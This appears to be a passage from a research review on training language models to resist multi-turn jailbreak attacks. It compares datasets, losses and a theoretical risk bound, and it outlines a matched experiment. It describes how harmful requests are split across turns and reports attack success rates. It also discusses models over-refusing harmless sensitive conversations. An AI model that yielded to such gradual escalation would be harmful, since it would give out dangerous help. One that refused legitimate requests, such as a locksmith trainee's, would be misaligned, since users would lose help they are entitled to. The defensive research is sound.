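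Training on multi-turn conversations can improve safety even without rejected responses. *X-Teaming* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 14,000 attack conversations lowered the average multi-turn attack success rate to 20.8 percent, compared with 29.0 percent for SafeMTData. The first dataset is more than eight times the size of SafeMTData, so this doesn't show which conversations are better.

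Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, also do without fixed pairs. Their dataset has 11,270 conversations that include images. They first fine-tune a model on about 500 examples, mostly refusals, then use reinforcement learning with eight sampled versions of each conversation. Each turn's weight in the reward grows with

$$U_t = \text{Var}_t \, e^{-\bar{r}_t}$$

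where $\text{Var}_t$ is the variance of the safety scores at that turn and $\bar{r}_t$ is their average. Training therefore concentrates on turns where the model is sometimes safe and sometimes not. This is another way to find risky turns, and it doesn't require anyone to label an innocent-looking reply as bad.

They compared their method with models trained on existing preference datasets, which are mostly single-turn. On eight-turn conversations, one of these datasets, SPA-VL, lowered a Qwen model's attack success rate from 48.9 to 30.9 percent, while their own method lowered it to 28.1 percent. So single-turn pairs can protect longer conversations, but here they also made the model less helpful. A judge found the SPA-VL model more helpful than the original in 33 percent of decided comparisons, compared with 63 percent for the new method. In a second model, SPA-VL raised refusals of one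 set of harmless prompts from 17 to 27 percent.

### How far single-turn pairs can reach

In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained only on 400 single-turn pairs and tested on seven multi-turn attacks. Ordinary DPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average attack success rate only slightly, from 59.9 to 58.9 percent, and W-DOOR, a token-weighted dual-objective method, lowered it to 59.3 percent. Training on the same pairs with a new loss lowered it to 27.1 percent.

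The new loss changes both sides of the pair. On the chosen side, it gives more weight to tokens that lead towards a refusal, including those before the refusal is explicit. On the rejected side, it acts on up to ten tokens whose probability has risen most, or fallen least, since training began, together with the model's likely alternatives to them. Removing the rejected side raised the ASR from 27.1 to 34.9 percent, while removing the weighting on the chosen side raised it to 50.4 percent, which suggests that this weighting contributed more of the gain.

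Li and colleagues also derive a bound that separates coverage from the strength of training:

$$\text{risk} \le \big[1 - \rho\,(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta})\big]\,B + L$$

$B$ measures how much unsafe probability the original model would have in the conversations the trained model encounters, and $\rho$ is the share of $B$ that arises in situations matching a training pair. $\Delta$ is how far training lowered unsafe probabilities on those pairs, $\varepsilon$ is how much a change of context can distort that effect, and $L$ is any increase in risk elsewhere. With $\Delta = 3$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $L = 0$, covering 80 percent of the risk lowers the bound to 31 percent of $B$, while covering 40 percent lowers it only to 65 percent. If $\varepsilon$ rises to 1.5, the bound does not fall, however wide the coverage.

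Multi-turn pairs could help by raising $\rho$ or lowering $\varepsilon$, since the training contexts would look more like real attacks. Stronger suppression of rejected replies would raise $\Delta$. The bound depends on assumptions that may not hold for real models, and Li and colleagues trained no model on multi-turn pairs. Their results show that training methods can get much more out of single-turn pairs than DPO does, but not that multi-turn pairs are unnecessary.

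### What a matched comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would train copies of one model on sets that differ in as little as possible:

| Training set | Prompt | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Single request | The final request, reworded to make sense alone | Harmful instructions |
| Merged conversation | All the user's messages in one prompt | The same instructions |
| Multi-turn, last reply | The full conversation | The same instructions |
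| Multi-turn, earlier reply | The conversation up to a risky turn | The reply that led towards harm |

Every set would need the same harmful goals, number of pairs, training loss and source of replies. The sets that end with the final request could also use the same refusals. Pairs that target an earlier reply need a different chosen response, so the researchers would have to match its length and style to those refusals instead. Training another copy of the model only on the multi-turn refusals would show how much of any effect comes from covering multi-turn conversations, rather than from the rejected replies.

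Splitting a request across turns can change an attack's success rate even when the user's messages stay the same, so the merged version is worth including. Jiang and colleagues put all the user's messages from their attack into a single prompt. Against Llama3-70B, the merged prompt succeeded 20.4 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 to 77.1 percent for the multi-turn versions. Against Llama3-8B, it did better than the multi-turn versions, succeeding 36.8 percent of the time compared with 13.4 to 23.2 percent.

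The researchers should then test each model on both single-turn attacks and multi-turn attacks that were not used to build the training data. They would also have to define a successful attack. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if any reply is harmful, which makes long conversations look riskier than they would if only the last reply were judged. If every reply had an independent 10 percent chance of being harmful, a five-turn conversation would have a 41 percent chance of containing at least one harmful reply.

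### Long harmless conversations about sensitive subjects

Rejecting earlier replies creates a risk of over-refusal. When MUSE has a model rewrite a risky reply, the instructions include the attacker's hidden goal, so in the padlock example, the chosen reply to the second question could respond to a burglary the user hasn't mentioned yet. A trainee locksmith might have the same conversation up to that point. Conversations like this come from attacks in the training data, but most of them are probably innocent in ordinary use.

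The Red Queen scenario has the same problem. Some people do fear that a relative is planning violence, and they may need several messages to explain why. A model trained to distrust that story could refuse to discuss warning signs or how to contact the police.

MUSE includes no test of over-refusal. XSTest and OR-Bench consist of single prompts, so they can't show whether a model becomes more likely to refuse as a harmless conversation continues. Adding ordinary conversations to the training data may not be enough to prevent over-refusal. Half of ShallowDefend's training conversations were harmless and similar in length to the attacks, yet Llama's refusals on XSTest still doubled, and a larger harmless share reduced over-refusal only slightly. The harmless conversations came from a general chat dataset, so probably few of them dealt with subjects that also come up in attacks.

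As with single prompts, harmless examples would be more useful if they closely resembled the harmful ones. For example, two conversations could start with the same questions about padlocks, after which one user asks about getting into a neighbour's shed and the other about getting into their own. The rejected reply to the owner would be a needless refusal. The earlier messages alone then wouldn't show whether the model should refuse.
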